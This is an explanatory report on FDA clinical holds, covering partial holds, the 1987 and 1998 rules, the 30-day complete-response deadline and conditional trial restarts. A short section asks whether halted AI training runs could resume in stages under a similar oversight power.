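# Partial clinical holds and conditional trial restarts at the FDA, and whether halted AI training could resume the same way

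## What a clinical hold stops and who can lift it

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one already under way. The order may cover all human testing of a drug or only part of it, such as one trial, one dose level or the enrollment of new patients. The FDA can later lift the hold entirely or let the work resume within limits.

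### The filing and the trials under it

Under federal law, a company may not ship a drug across state lines until FDA has approved it for sale. *SOPP 8201* (2023), the staff procedure of the FDA center that handles biological products such as gene therapies, describes an investigational new drug application (IND) as a request for an exemption from that ban so that people can take the drug in a trial. The sponsor is whoever takes responsibility for the trial and files the IND, usually a drug company, though it can also be a university, a government agency or a single doctor. The current federal regulations, published online in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, require the sponsor to submit a plan for the coming year, a protocol (the written plan of each trial), details of how it makes the drug, the results of animal tests and any earlier experience in humans. The IND takes effect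 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA clears it sooner or imposes a hold, so a first trial can begin without anyone at FDA signing off.

Testing generally runs through three phases, which can overlap. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, generally 20 to 80 of them, to learn what the body does with it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and examines its common short-term risks. Phase 3 enrolls from several hundred to several thousand people and provides most of the evidence on benefit and risk that FDA needs to decide on approval.

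Most dose-raising happens in phase 1. Usually, a small group of participants, called a cohort, takes a low dose while researchers watch for harm, and the next cohort takes more only if the results are tolerable. The protocol must state how the sponsor will set each dose, the highest planned dose and how long each person will take the drug. Doses may also need to be spaced out within a cohort. FDA's public guide *IND Application Procedures* includes among its sample reasons for a hold a trial in which every participant would take the drug at the same time, when the drug has a high potential for a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

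A sponsor that wants to exceed the dose in the protocol must file a protocol amendment, but it does not have to wait for FDA approval. Under the eCFR text, the change can go ahead once the sponsor has submitted it to FDA and an ethics board has approved it. A change that removes an immediate hazard can go ahead at once, with notice afterwards. FDA's comments on a running trial are also only advisory unless they come with a hold order. Short of ending the IND, a hold is therefore the main way FDA can turn a concern about a trial into a binding order.

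A trial's sponsor, investigators and ethics board all make decisions long before FDA steps in. The sponsor designs the trial, picks the investigators and monitors the results. It has 15 calendar days to report a potential serious risk to FDA, and 7 to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. The investigators, typically doctors at hospitals and clinics, obtain each participant's consent, give the drug and must tell the sponsor immediately of any serious adverse event. The ethics board, known in the US as an institutional review board, must approve the study before it starts and keep reviewing it.

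Many trials also have a data monitoring board, a panel of outside experts that examines results as they come in and advises the sponsor whether to continue, stop or change the dose. The company PepGen had one for FREEDOM2, its trial of a drug for the muscle disease myotonic dystrophy. The board recommended a higher dose, and patients in Canada and the United Kingdom then received 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to Pharmacally's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on PepGen’s FREEDOM2-DM1 Trial of PGN-EDODM1*.

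### Full and partial holds

A full hold delays or suspends every trial under an IND. FDA guidance from October 2000 called this a complete hold. A partial hold allows some trials, or some parts of a protocol, to go ahead but not others. The definitions in *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the manual of FDA's drug center, also cover cases where FDA may let current trials continue but bar the sponsor from starting new ones until it has fixed a problem.

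A hold can stop part of a trial and let the rest continue. *Clinical Holds*, a note for drug companies by the law firm Goodwin, gives the familiar example of a trial that keeps treating enrolled patients but takes no new ones. If the problem is in manufacturing, the firm adds, a company with enough unaffected batches can argue for continuing with those. FDA's 2002 draft *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* covers holds on a single study site whose investigator has seriously broken the rules or submitted false information. FDA often gives a hold order by telephone, and Goodwin warns that many companies can finish the call without knowing whether their hold is full or partial.

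After a sponsor has answered FDA's objections, the drug center can keep the full hold, lift it, or replace it with a partial hold, under which trials proceed "with specific restrictions". The third option is the closest thing to a formal conditional restart in FDA's written procedure.

### Patients already taking the drug

If a trial has not begun, a hold means that no one gets the drug. If it is under way, the hold stops enrollment, and patients already on the drug should come off it unless FDA specifically permits them to continue in the interest of their safety. According to *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice from the US National Institutes of Health, FDA may allow dosing to continue where the potential benefits outweigh the risks of continued treatment. A patient whose tumor is shrinking would be an obvious candidate. Sponsors also have a reason to ask for this exception, because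 a break in dosing disrupts the data from everyone already enrolled.

The default works only if a doctor can withdraw the treatment, which isn't always possible. In late 2025 FDA placed a hold on two phase 3 trials of nex-z, a gene-editing therapy from Intellia Therapeutics for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves. The trials had enrolled nearly 700 patients, and the company estimated that 450 had received the therapy, according to AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia's Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025). Nex-z is a single infusion that makes a lasting change to liver cells, so doctors could not withdraw it from patients who had already received it and could only monitor them more closely.

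### Pauses, holds and terminations

Intellia paused its trials after a patient was hospitalized with very high levels of liver enzymes, a sign of liver injury, which met pausing criteria in the trials' own protocols. Under the IND rules, a sponsor that pauses voluntarily can also restart voluntarily, provided its ethics boards approve any change to the protocol. But if a sponsor concludes that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must discontinue the trials that present the risk as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after deciding that they should end.

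FDA may then add a hold to the pause, which changes who can restart the trial. Ordinarily, its staff must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. In September 2023, FDA's biologics center added an exception for cases where a sponsor has reported a "safety stop" and is investigating the cause.

Gibney (2026) reported in *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials* that two trials of KITE-753, a lymphoma treatment that uses engineered immune cells, went from a voluntary pause to a partial hold in 2026. Gibney attributes the hold to the company, but a clinical hold is by definition an FDA order, so a company cannot place one on itself.

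Terminating an IND goes further than a hold and requires more steps from FDA. The sponsor must end every trial under the IND and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. FDA normally proposes the termination in writing, gives the sponsor 30 days to explain or correct the problem, and offers a hearing if it rejects the reply. It can skip these steps only when a trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to health, and the director of the drug or biologics center must then issue the notice. Even in that case, the director can reinstate the IND if the sponsor later removes the danger. A long hold can also lead to termination. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, FDA may declare the IND inactive, and it may terminate the IND after five inactive years.

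### The division director's decision

FDA makes decisions about holds at a fairly low level of the agency. The director of the division that reviews the IND decides whether to impose, modify or lift a hold. The grounds range from danger to participants to missing information. In the drug center, specialist reviewers write recommendations, and their team leaders sign them or file a separate memo of disagreement. The division director then makes the final decision, after talking to the office director above if that seems necessary. Under FDA's manual, only division directors and acting division directors have this power, and they can't delegate it. The regulation is a little looser, since it also allows a director's designee to authorize a trial to resume. At the biologics center, the clinical division director makes the decision and signs the letters.

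Only FDA can lift a hold. The sponsor cannot resume the trial until FDA notifies it that it may, even if an ethics board or data monitoring board considers the trial safe. FDA has 30 days to answer a complete reply from the sponsor, but the trial stays on hold if FDA misses that deadline. By contrast, a first trial under a new IND can begin if FDA does not respond. A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask FDA to reconsider. In a scientific dispute, it can also request a meeting with the reviewers and their managers and suggest that FDA bring in outside experts.

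### Trial sites abroad

A hold applies to the IND, so it covers only the sites under that IND. Sponsors may run a foreign study under an IND but do not have to (FDA, 2012). The Danish Medicines Agency's *Clinical trials under US legislation* includes a mixed option, with the American sites under the IND and the others outside it. According to FDA's draft guidance (2021), a foreign site under the IND must follow all the IND rules unless FDA grants a waiver, and that includes obeying a hold. The local regulator oversees any site outside the IND.

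PepGen's FREEDOM2 trial continued abroad after FDA put it on partial hold in March 2026 over questions about laboratory and animal studies. Patients were still being dosed in the United Kingdom and Canada, and the company had just received clearance to start in South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, according to PepGen's *News Releases* (2026). No American patient had yet enrolled, according to pharmaphorum's *PepGen slumps as FDA places hold on lead drug*, so the hold interrupted nobody's treatment, but it delayed collecting data for a future US application. Stifel analyst Paul Matteis found the timing confusing because FDA had had the mouse data since mid-2024, BioPharma Dive reported. He guessed that the company's bid to open US sites had prompted reviewers to revisit the old results.

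FDA can also stop work in the US because of evidence from abroad. After a participant died suddenly at a foreign site, FDA halted new enrollment at the American sites of ENIGMA-TRS 2, a phase 3 schizophrenia trial by Newron Pharmaceuticals, although the investigator had judged the death unrelated to the drug. A companion global trial with more than 400 patients continued, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Newron Pauses Enrollment of New Participants at US Sites*.

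FDA has leverage over foreign trials because companies want to sell in the US. It accepts a foreign study run outside the IND system as support for an application only if the study followed good clinical practice, including ethics review and informed consent, and FDA can inspect the site to check the data. FDA can use this leverage when a company applies for approval, but not to stop dosing immediately. The easier it is to run trials elsewhere, the less a US hold can stop. The US government has been trying to bring early trials home. Gardner (2026), in *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, reported that the health department planned reforms in June 2026 to attract companies that might otherwise start overseas. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, described a pilot program that FDA launched in September to get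 drugs into human testing sooner.

### The question for AI

Whether a similar power could work for artificial intelligence is a newer question. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run uses. During the run, the developer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, to test or return to later. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, especially whether it has dangerous abilities. If an evaluation had an alarming result and the developer or a government halted the run, could training resume from a checkpoint in stages, with less compute at first and under stated conditions, much as a drug trial can resume at a lower dose in fewer patients? And who would decide when it could resume, as the division director does for a drug trial?

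## How the 1987 rules allowed part of a trial to be stopped

FDA was stopping trials, or parts of a company's testing program, before it had written rules for doing so. According to FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), the agency could order a sponsor to "stop or limit" particular studies under an IND. The existing regulations did not list the problems that would justify such an order. FDA did not have to explain its orders, and sponsors had no effective way to appeal them. Reviewers also sent "deficiency letters" about technical problems. It was unclear whether these letters were binding, so some sponsors apparently treated them as if they were.

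FDA published the final version, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, in March 1987 after receiving more than 50 comments, and it took effect that June. Its rules on holds are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 312.42 (21 CFR 312.42). FDA wanted to give sponsors more freedom in early research. In 1983 it had estimated that narrower grounds for stopping Phase 1 trials would cut the number of commercial INDs on hold by about 30 percent.

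### Grounds for a hold

Under the 1987 text, FDA could hold a Phase 1 trial if it found any of the following:

- Participants face, or would face, "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure, which tells the doctors in the trial what is known about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
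- The IND contains too little information to assess the risks.

FDA can stop a Phase 1 trial solely because information is missing, without showing that the drug is dangerous. FDA's own summary of the rule was narrower than the text, describing Phase 1 holds as limited to cases of unreasonable and significant risk. The grounds for a hold are also broader than they appear. Poor manufacturing is listed only as a ground for terminating an IND, but FDA explained that it would hold a trial if a manufacturing defect put participants at unreasonable and significant risk.

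In Phases 2 and 3, FDA could also hold a trial whose protocol was "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". One commenter wanted the same ground to apply in Phase 1, arguing that nobody can judge a trial's safety without judging its science. Others thought FDA should not stop any trial over its scientific quality alone, or interrupt an expensive study without a well-founded concern about safety.

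FDA justified the difference between the phases partly by noting that about 80 percent of early investigations never led to an application to sell the drug, so perfecting the design of all of them would waste effort. Later trials also supersede the Phase 1 results. A badly designed Phase 3 trial is a bigger problem because it exposes many more people to risk and may produce nothing FDA can use to decide on approval. FDA chose the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself, so that reviewers would not hold trials over trivial or easily corrected flaws.

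The FDA conceded that some poor Phase 1 trials would now go ahead. It considered this unlikely to happen often or do much harm, though it gave no figures. It also kept the power to act on design flaws that affect participants' safety, which answers much of the objection about judging safety without considering the science. The rule still allows a Phase 1 trial that is acceptably safe but teaches researchers very little.

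### One study, or one investigator's part of it

Partial holds come from one sentence in the rule, which allows a hold order to apply to "one or more of the investigations covered by an IND". A sponsor with three trials under one IND could therefore have one put on hold and continue the other two. The 1987 text does not use the term "partial hold" or mention stopping a single dose level.

One commenter asked about a study with six investigators, only one of them unqualified, and thought it unreasonable to halt the whole study. FDA agreed that the order would ordinarily cover only the unqualified investigator's work. This meant that a hold could now stop one investigator's part of a trial while the rest continued, as well as stop one trial while another continued.

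Sponsors need to know which studies a limited hold covers, so FDA added a requirement that the division director, or someone acting for the director, name the affected studies when first announcing the hold. The director must also briefly explain the reasons at that point and send a written explanation later. FDA had proposed to send the written explanation within 15 days, but extended the limit to 30 because 15 might be too short to prepare a complete one.

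### The dispute over notice and hearings

Several commenters wanted more protection for sponsors before a hold took effect. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold for safety reasons, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to speak to the responsible official first. Another accepted immediate holds where participants' safety or rights were at stake, but argued that any other hold should wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing.

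FDA refused both requests. It argued that its reviewers had little time because a trial could begin 30 days after the sponsor filed the IND, and the sponsor could then significantly change the trial "without any advance notice to FDA". It considered informal holds a consequence of that process.

The point about advance notice was overstated. Under the same rule, a sponsor generally had to submit a significant protocol change to FDA before making it, except for urgent safety fixes and Phase 1 changes that did not significantly affect safety. FDA would therefore usually learn of the most important changes beforehand, but it lacked time to review them because, as it told another commenter, submitting an amendment did not delay the change. If the ethics board had already approved a higher dose, a sponsor could notify FDA and give the dose the same day.

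This is still a good argument for fast holds when safety is in question, because patients could receive several more doses in 48 hours. It is also a good argument against suspending a hold during an appeal, because a trial might enroll all its patients before the hearing, and a proposed trial could begin while its sponsor was still contesting the hold. It is a weaker argument against requiring notice before a hold for design problems in a trial already under way, because a few more days would rarely hurt anyone. FDA replied only that it could not specify "in the abstract" how much notice to give, and did not discuss a separate notice period for design problems.

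FDA said its process required informality, but it had also chosen that process. In 1983 FDA saw no need to make sponsors wait for written approval before starting a trial, so it depended on being able to stop trials quickly. A regulator of AI training that had no power to approve runs in advance would also depend on being able to stop them quickly.

The hearing the commenter wanted exists only for terminations. In 1983 FDA described a hold as temporary and a termination as more final. But a hold has no time limit, so a trial can stay stopped for years without its sponsor gaining the right to a hearing.

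### Discussion before a hold and permission to resume

FDA accepted a duty to try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, except in urgent cases. One commenter complained that this could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal meeting. FDA promised a good-faith attempt but would not define it further, because the right approach would depend on how urgent the danger was and who was available.

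FDA's biologics center has since given its staff more detailed instructions in a procedure called *SOPP 8201*. For a new IND, staff should aim to ask the sponsor for any missing information by day 21 of the 30-day review, if resources allow. The head of the branch that raised the concern must agree with it before staff contact the sponsor, and should join any calls about a trial that is already running. If staff cannot reach the sponsor by telephone, they announce the hold by email or fax. They may then arrange a call to clarify the reasons, but the sponsor is not supposed to use it to argue against the hold.

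The 1987 rule gave sponsors two ways to resume a trial. Usually, the sponsor had to correct the problem or otherwise satisfy FDA, and then the division director had to tell the sponsor that the trial could proceed. The proposed rule had let only the director give this permission. At a commenter's suggestion, FDA let the director's designee give it too, and allowed either of them to do so by telephone.

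The other way to resume required no further permission. If the hold order allowed it, the sponsor could resume the trial as soon as it had made the correction specified in the order. FDA could therefore write a conditional restart into the order on the day it stopped the trial and leave the sponsor to decide when it had met the condition.

FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) abolished this option, effective April 1999. FDA explained that the provision did not reflect how it used holds. If a sponsor could fix a problem without FDA checking the result, the two sides could generally settle it by discussion, without a hold. Since then, every restart after a hold has required notice from FDA. The same document implemented a 1997 law that set a deadline for FDA's replies to sponsors. That law also confirmed FDA's power to impose holds, which had previously been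 set out only in its regulations.

### Inactive status

Several commenters wanted FDA to declare an IND inactive after a year on hold only if the sponsor had stopped contesting the hold. FDA kept the power to do so even during a dispute, so that it could "clear the books", and thought a year was generally more than enough time to try to resolve the problem. Before declaring an IND inactive, FDA must notify the sponsor and allow 30 days for a reply. It accepted that a continuing dispute over the hold might be a legitimate reason to keep the IND active.

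Once an IND is inactive, the sponsor must tell the investigators and have the remaining drug returned or disposed of. It no longer has to file annual reports. This helped companies, some of which had been filing reports on dormant drugs because they feared FDA would otherwise treat the IND as abandoned and make its data public. To start testing again, the sponsor must submit a new plan and protocols and wait up to 30 days, as it would with a new IND. FDA wanted this wait because new scientific knowledge might have changed the assessment of the risks.

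A partial hold that leaves one trial running does not start the one-year count toward inactive status. But FDA can also declare an IND inactive if no one has entered a trial under it for two years, so a long ban on new enrollment could lead to the same result.

### Appeals

The 1983 proposal included a formal appeals process, which FDA had already begun to use. The sponsor asked the division in writing to reconsider, and if the answer was unacceptable, the center's management automatically reviewed the issue. FDA aimed to finish within 60 days. Commenters found the process too complex for minor complaints and too inflexible for major scientific disputes, and FDA admitted that sponsors had rarely used it successfully.

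The final rule replaced it with less formal procedures. An ombudsman would handle administrative problems, such as late replies or trouble scheduling a meeting. Scientific disputes would be discussed informally with the reviewers and their managers, in talks and meetings. Some commenters wanted a right to take disputes to one of FDA's standing committees of outside experts. FDA refused because the committees met too rarely to hear every dispute, though it could still consult them when it chose.

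FDA returned to a formal process after Congress told it in 1997 to have adequate procedures for scientific disputes. FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017) lists both full and partial holds among the decisions that a sponsor can appeal above the division. The sponsor must first ask the division to reconsider, without submitting new data or analyses. It can then appeal to the next level of management, which for most drugs aims to respond within 30 days. The trial stays on hold in the meantime. FDA generally accepts appeals only from the sponsor, so a patient who loses access to a drug because of a hold usually has no formal way to challenge it.

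### Changes to the grounds since 1987

The original grounds for holding Phase 1, 2 and 3 trials remain in force, with the same wording, according to the current eCFR text. FDA has amended the section seven times, most recently in August 2009, and most of the grounds it added concern particular kinds of trial.

An addition to the rules in June 2000 lets FDA stop a trial if the sponsor excludes men or women who could have children on the grounds that the drug might harm their fertility or future offspring. It applies only to drugs for life-threatening diseases that affect both sexes. According to BioCentury's *New FDA rule on clinical trial subjects* (2000), FDA was responding to the past exclusion of women from early trials over such risks. Exceptions include a single-sex trial when the sponsor is running another that admits the other sex.

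Other additions cover trials without the usual informed consent and expanded access, in which patients receive an unapproved drug mainly as treatment. FDA can also hold a trial that is not "adequate and well-controlled", meaning not rigorous enough to provide the main evidence that a drug works, for reasons beyond danger to participants. It may do so if the trial is drawing patients away from a more rigorous one, if there is not enough of the drug for both, or if another drug available to the same patients has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. The FDA commissioner can also stop such a trial by deciding that it is not in the public interest.

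In those three situations, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), FDA ordinarily intends the hold to apply only to "additional enrollment" in trials without a concurrent control group. Patients already receiving the drug can continue, whereas a hold under the general rule would normally take them off it.

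## The sponsor's complete response and the 30-day deadline, 1997 to 2023

Until 1997, FDA had no deadline for answering a sponsor that wanted a hold lifted. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 105–115*, 1997) created one. Under section 117, FDA must answer "any written request" to remove a hold within 30 days of receiving it, in writing and with reasons. The sponsor's request must include "sufficient information to support the removal" of the hold.

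Congress also required FDA to state the basis for each hold, including the specific information it relied on, and to confirm the hold in writing. Without that explanation, a sponsor would have to guess which evidence to address.

### What starts the clock

FDA added the deadline to its regulations in December 1998 but changed what starts the 30 days. Under the rule, they begin when the agency has received both a written request and a "complete response" to the issues that led to the hold. FDA presented this as a requirement of the Act, although the phrase "complete response" does not appear in section 117. It also cited the wrong paragraph of the amended law, the one about starting new trials.

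The phrase "complete response" came from FDA's fee program, created by a 1992 law, in which drug companies pay toward the cost of FDA's reviews and FDA commits to performance goals. When the program was due for renewal, the health secretary wrote to Congress endorsing a goal of answering each complete response within 30 days, according to FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000). FDA therefore had two 30-day commitments with different triggers, and in 1998 it applied the narrower trigger to both.

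There is a good argument for FDA's reading. If any letter could start the 30-day period, a sponsor could send a one-line request every month, and reviewers would have to repeat the same written refusal each time. Presumably to prevent this, Congress required requests to include sufficient information. Oddly, FDA's 2000 guidance quotes the sentence about "any written request" but omits the next one, which is the best support for FDA's reading.

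But a sponsor may be able to provide sufficient information without answering every issue. Suppose a hold letter lists five problems. The sponsor has fixed four and believes that the fifth, a missing animal study, is no reason to keep the trial stopped. Under the Act, the sponsor could plausibly argue that FDA owes it a decision within 30 days, even if the decision is no. Under the rule, the 30 days can't start until the sponsor has addressed all five problems, however long the slowest takes. FDA also decides whether a response is complete, which gives the agency some control over its own deadline.

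FDA adopted the rule through a shortened procedure for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. It would have withdrawn the rule if anyone had submitted a significant objection by March 1, 1999. The rule took effect that April, and its wording is unchanged in the current eCFR.

### Performance goals

Under the fee program, FDA committed to answering at least 75 percent of complete responses on time in fiscal 1998 and at least 90 percent in fiscal 1999 through 2002. According to FDA's *Revised Guidance for Industry on Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses* (2000), these goals cover only commercial INDs, which usually belong to companies, while the 30-day deadline covers every IND. A university doctor whose trial is on hold is entitled to an answer within the same 30 days, but a late answer would not normally count against FDA's goal. Weeks of correspondence over an incomplete response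 would not count either, because the 30 days would not have begun.

FDA still makes commitments about holds, in a separate section of its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. The current program expires in September 2027, and FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting the fees, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). In negotiations over the goals for fiscal 2028 through 2032, industry accepted FDA's proposed changes to the section on holds, according to FDA minutes. If Congress let the program lapse, FDA would still have to answer within 30 days, because that duty comes from section 117, not the fee agreement.

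### From the hold letter to FDA's answer

Both FDA centers still work from the 2000 guidance *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds (Revised)*, which the agency lists as final. Each center also has its own staff instructions. The drug center uses MAPP 6030.1, which still appears in its February 2018 version in FDA's list of current procedures, *Phase 1 IND Procedures and Policies*. The biologics center uses SOPP 8201, with a revision dated January 14, 2026.

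The process starts with the hold letter, which FDA must send within 30 days of imposing the hold. The letter gives the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. FDA can raise other concerns in the same letter, but it should clearly mark them as "nonhold" issues, which the sponsor does not have to resolve before the trial can resume.

FDA asks the sponsor to type "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large, bold letters at the top of the response's cover letter and to address any nonhold issues in a separate submission. Combining the two can cause delay. The biologics center does not have to review answers to nonhold issues within 30 days if they arrive with the hold response.

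Next, FDA checks whether the response is complete, which at the drug center means that the sponsor has addressed every deficiency in the hold letter. Under the FDA manual, addressing a deficiency is different from resolving it. If FDA asked for a toxicity study and the sponsor submits one with worrying results, the sponsor has addressed the issue. FDA must then answer within 30 days, but it may well refuse to lift the hold. A sponsor that only promises to do the study later has probably not addressed the issue.

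It is less clear what happens if the sponsor argues that the study is unnecessary. The biologics center defines a complete response slightly differently, as one that its staff consider adequate for deciding whether to lift or continue the hold. A careful argument might therefore count as addressing the issue at the drug center but still be incomplete at the biologics center, if reviewers there could not decide without the data. The difference may be small in practice, since the biologics center's procedure elsewhere also describes a complete response as one that addresses all the issues.

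The centers differ more clearly in how quickly they tell a sponsor that its response is incomplete. The drug center does so within 14 days. The biologics center allows itself 30 days, the maximum in the 2000 guidance, and added a letter for this purpose to its written procedure in September 2023. In either case, the 30-day clock for a decision does not start until FDA has what it considers a complete response.

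Sometimes the missing information belongs to another company. A supplier can give FDA confidential details of an ingredient or manufacturing process in a master file, which FDA consults without showing it to the sponsor. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CBER updates two guides for staff on reviewing INDs* that the January revision added instructions for cases where such a file is inadequate. FDA gives the details of the deficiency to the supplier and may tell the sponsor only the general subject, even though the sponsor may have to answer for it. The supplier then has to correct the file and confirm the correction in a signed letter to the sponsor, which submits the letter to FDA.

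A complete response follows the same review path as the decision to impose a hold, ending with the division director. The biologics center gives priority to INDs that were already in effect when it imposed the hold. For these INDs, it also tries to settle remaining issues with the sponsor before the deadline.

Anything the sponsor adds during the review can delay FDA's answer. Under FDA's guidance, an addition does not extend the 30-day clock, but the division may either review the new material in the time remaining or stop the clock and start a new one from the day the material arrived. A sponsor that sends helpful data late in the review therefore risks a longer wait.

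FDA can then lift the hold, replace it with a partial hold, or keep the trials stopped. It can give the decision by telephone first, but it must also put the decision in writing and explain why any part of the hold remains. The biologics center can combine these decisions in one letter, for example by lifting the hold on one trial and continuing it on another.

FDA can also continue a hold because the sponsor's response reveals a new deficiency. The sponsor then has to respond to the new issue and wait up to another 30 days, and FDA's rules do not limit the number of rounds. Continuing the hold is reasonable if new data show a new danger, but harder to justify if reviewers could have identified the problem in the original letter. Under the regulation, FDA is supposed to authorize a trial to resume when the sponsor corrects the deficiencies "previously cited" or otherwise satisfies the agency.

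### A worked example

Suppose FDA places a trial on hold by telephone on March 2, and the sponsor submits its response on June 1. The table shows each center's deadlines, first if the response is complete and then if the sponsor has to supply missing material on July 10.

| Event | Drug center | Biologics center |
|---|---|---|
| FDA imposes the hold | March 2 | March 2 |
| Hold letter due | April 1 | April 1 |
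| FDA receives the response | June 1 | June 1 |
| If complete: FDA's answer due | July 1 | July 1 |
| If incomplete: notice to the sponsor due | June 15 | July 1 |
| FDA receives the missing material | July 10 | July 10 |
| FDA's answer due | August 9 | August 9 |

If FDA takes all the time allowed, a sponsor that submits an incomplete response gets a decision 160 days after the hold began. Only the last 30 of those days count toward the 30-day deadline.

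The table makes the centers look more alike than they are, because it assumes the missing material arrives on July 10 in both cases. That gives the drug center's sponsor 25 days after the notice, but the biologics center's only nine. If the second sponsor also needed 25 days, it would finish on July 26 and might not get an answer until August 25.

Even a sponsor that responds quickly could lose two months. It can start working on its response after the telephone call, but it cannot be sure the response is complete until it has the letter. If the letter came on April 1 and the sponsor responded the same day, FDA would have until May 1 to answer.

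If the original response was complete but the sponsor sent more data on June 20, the division could still answer by July 1, or it could restart the 30-day period and answer by July 20.

### When FDA does not answer

If FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. When the review team realizes it will be late, it must call the sponsor to discuss the review's progress and what the team is doing to finish. Drug center staff also record the reason for the delay. Their manual describes such delays as rare.

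A new IND, by contrast, takes effect if FDA does not respond, and Congress wrote a similar rule into section 117, just before the provisions on holds. Elsewhere in the Act, it let companies begin distributing approved drugs with some manufacturing changes 30 days after notifying FDA, unless the agency tells them to wait for approval. Congress could have made FDA's silence count as permission for holds too, but it did not, and it did not say what should happen if FDA answered late. FDA's 1998 rule required the sponsor to wait.

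The difference makes sense for safety. When FDA does not object to a new IND, it has usually had a chance to look for problems and not found one serious enough to stop the trial. FDA has already found such a problem in a held trial, and its delay in answering is not evidence that the sponsor has fixed it. The delay hurts the sponsor and patients who might have benefited from the drug, and Section 117 does not provide compensation to either.

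The rules on inactive INDs complicate this. Once a long hold has made an IND inactive, the eCFR provision on restarting it lets trials resume 30 days after FDA receives the sponsor's new plan, unless FDA imposes a hold. Read alone, that provision would let a sponsor restart a long-held trial if FDA did not reply, which the sponsor could not do while the IND was active. But the rule on holds still requires FDA's permission before a held trial resumes, and nothing in either provision establishes which one prevails. FDA can avoid the problem by imposing a new hold within the 30 days.

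### Two ways to restart under conditions

A trial can restart under conditions in two ways. The sponsor can write the limits into its protocol, and FDA can then lift the hold. Or FDA can add limits the sponsor did not propose, in which case a partial hold remains.

Suppose FDA stops a trial because patients taking 100 milligrams of a drug have developed liver injuries. The sponsor could respond with a revised protocol that caps the dose at 50 milligrams and requires weekly liver tests. If FDA is satisfied, it lifts the hold and the trial resumes as proposed. The sponsor might instead defend the 100-milligram dose. If FDA accepts only part of the argument, it could let the trial resume at up to 50 milligrams and keep the higher dose on partial hold. Patients would receive the same dose either way, but the sponsor would need FDA's permission to raise it only under the partial hold.

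This distinction comes from the FDA guidance, which defines a partial hold at this stage as permission to proceed with restrictions "not proposed by the applicant". The drug center's 2018 manual is less precise, describing any permission to proceed with specific restrictions as a partial hold without mentioning who proposed them.

The two routes can be hard to tell apart because FDA and the sponsor talk during the review. A reviewer might suggest a lower dose by telephone, and the sponsor might put it in a revised protocol. FDA could then lift the hold completely, even though it had suggested the limit. The sponsor would have good reason to accept the lower dose, since it could announce that the hold was over and would keep control of the protocol. It would also run a small risk of delay, because the division could treat the revised protocol as a late addition and restart the 30-day clock.

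FDA and the sponsor may also agree on conditions before FDA imposes a hold. According to the guidance, they can resolve most potential holds through discussion, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring. The extra monitoring then becomes part of the protocol, and the trial is not counted among holds or restarts.

### Which limits the sponsor can later loosen

The sponsor must follow the limits in its protocol. FDA can move to terminate an IND if the sponsor runs its trials in a way that differs substantially from the protocol. But the sponsor can loosen those limits without FDA's consent by amending the protocol under 21 CFR 312.30, which requires notice to FDA and approval from the ethics board.

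The regulation gives several examples of changes that follow this procedure, and they include most of the limits that a sponsor might offer to get a hold lifted:

- raising the dose or treating patients for longer than the protocol allows
- significantly increasing the number of patients
- dropping a test that monitors safety
- adding or dropping a control group

Other limits would probably fall under the same procedure. For example, the regulation does not mention the interval between one participant's first dose and the next. But shortening an interval that FDA had wanted for safety reasons would almost certainly significantly affect participants' safety, which is enough to require an amendment.

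In Phase 1, a sponsor can even wait until its next annual report to tell FDA about changes that do not affect critical safety assessments. It can also add an investigator and notify FDA up to 30 days later. If a sponsor had promised to restart at only two experienced hospitals but had not written that limit into the protocol, it could add a third before telling FDA.

FDA cannot bind the sponsor by listing conditions in the letter that lifts the hold, because its comments are only advisory without a hold order. If it wants a dose cap that the sponsor cannot remove, it has to keep the higher dose on hold.

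A sponsor that got its hold lifted with a 50-milligram cap could therefore submit an amendment the following week and return to 100 milligrams as soon as the ethics board agreed. Doing so without new evidence would be foolish, because FDA could impose another hold and the sponsor will eventually need the agency's approval to sell the drug. The bigger risk is a gradual change that looks reasonable to the sponsor and the ethics board but would have worried FDA's reviewers. The sponsor can ask FDA to comment on an amendment, but it does not have to ask or wait for a reply.

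A partial hold gives FDA firmer control but takes longer. To remove the restriction, the sponsor has to submit another complete response and wait up to 30 days. If FDA wanted to approve three dose increases separately, its reviews could take 90 days, in addition to the time needed to treat patients and collect results at each dose.

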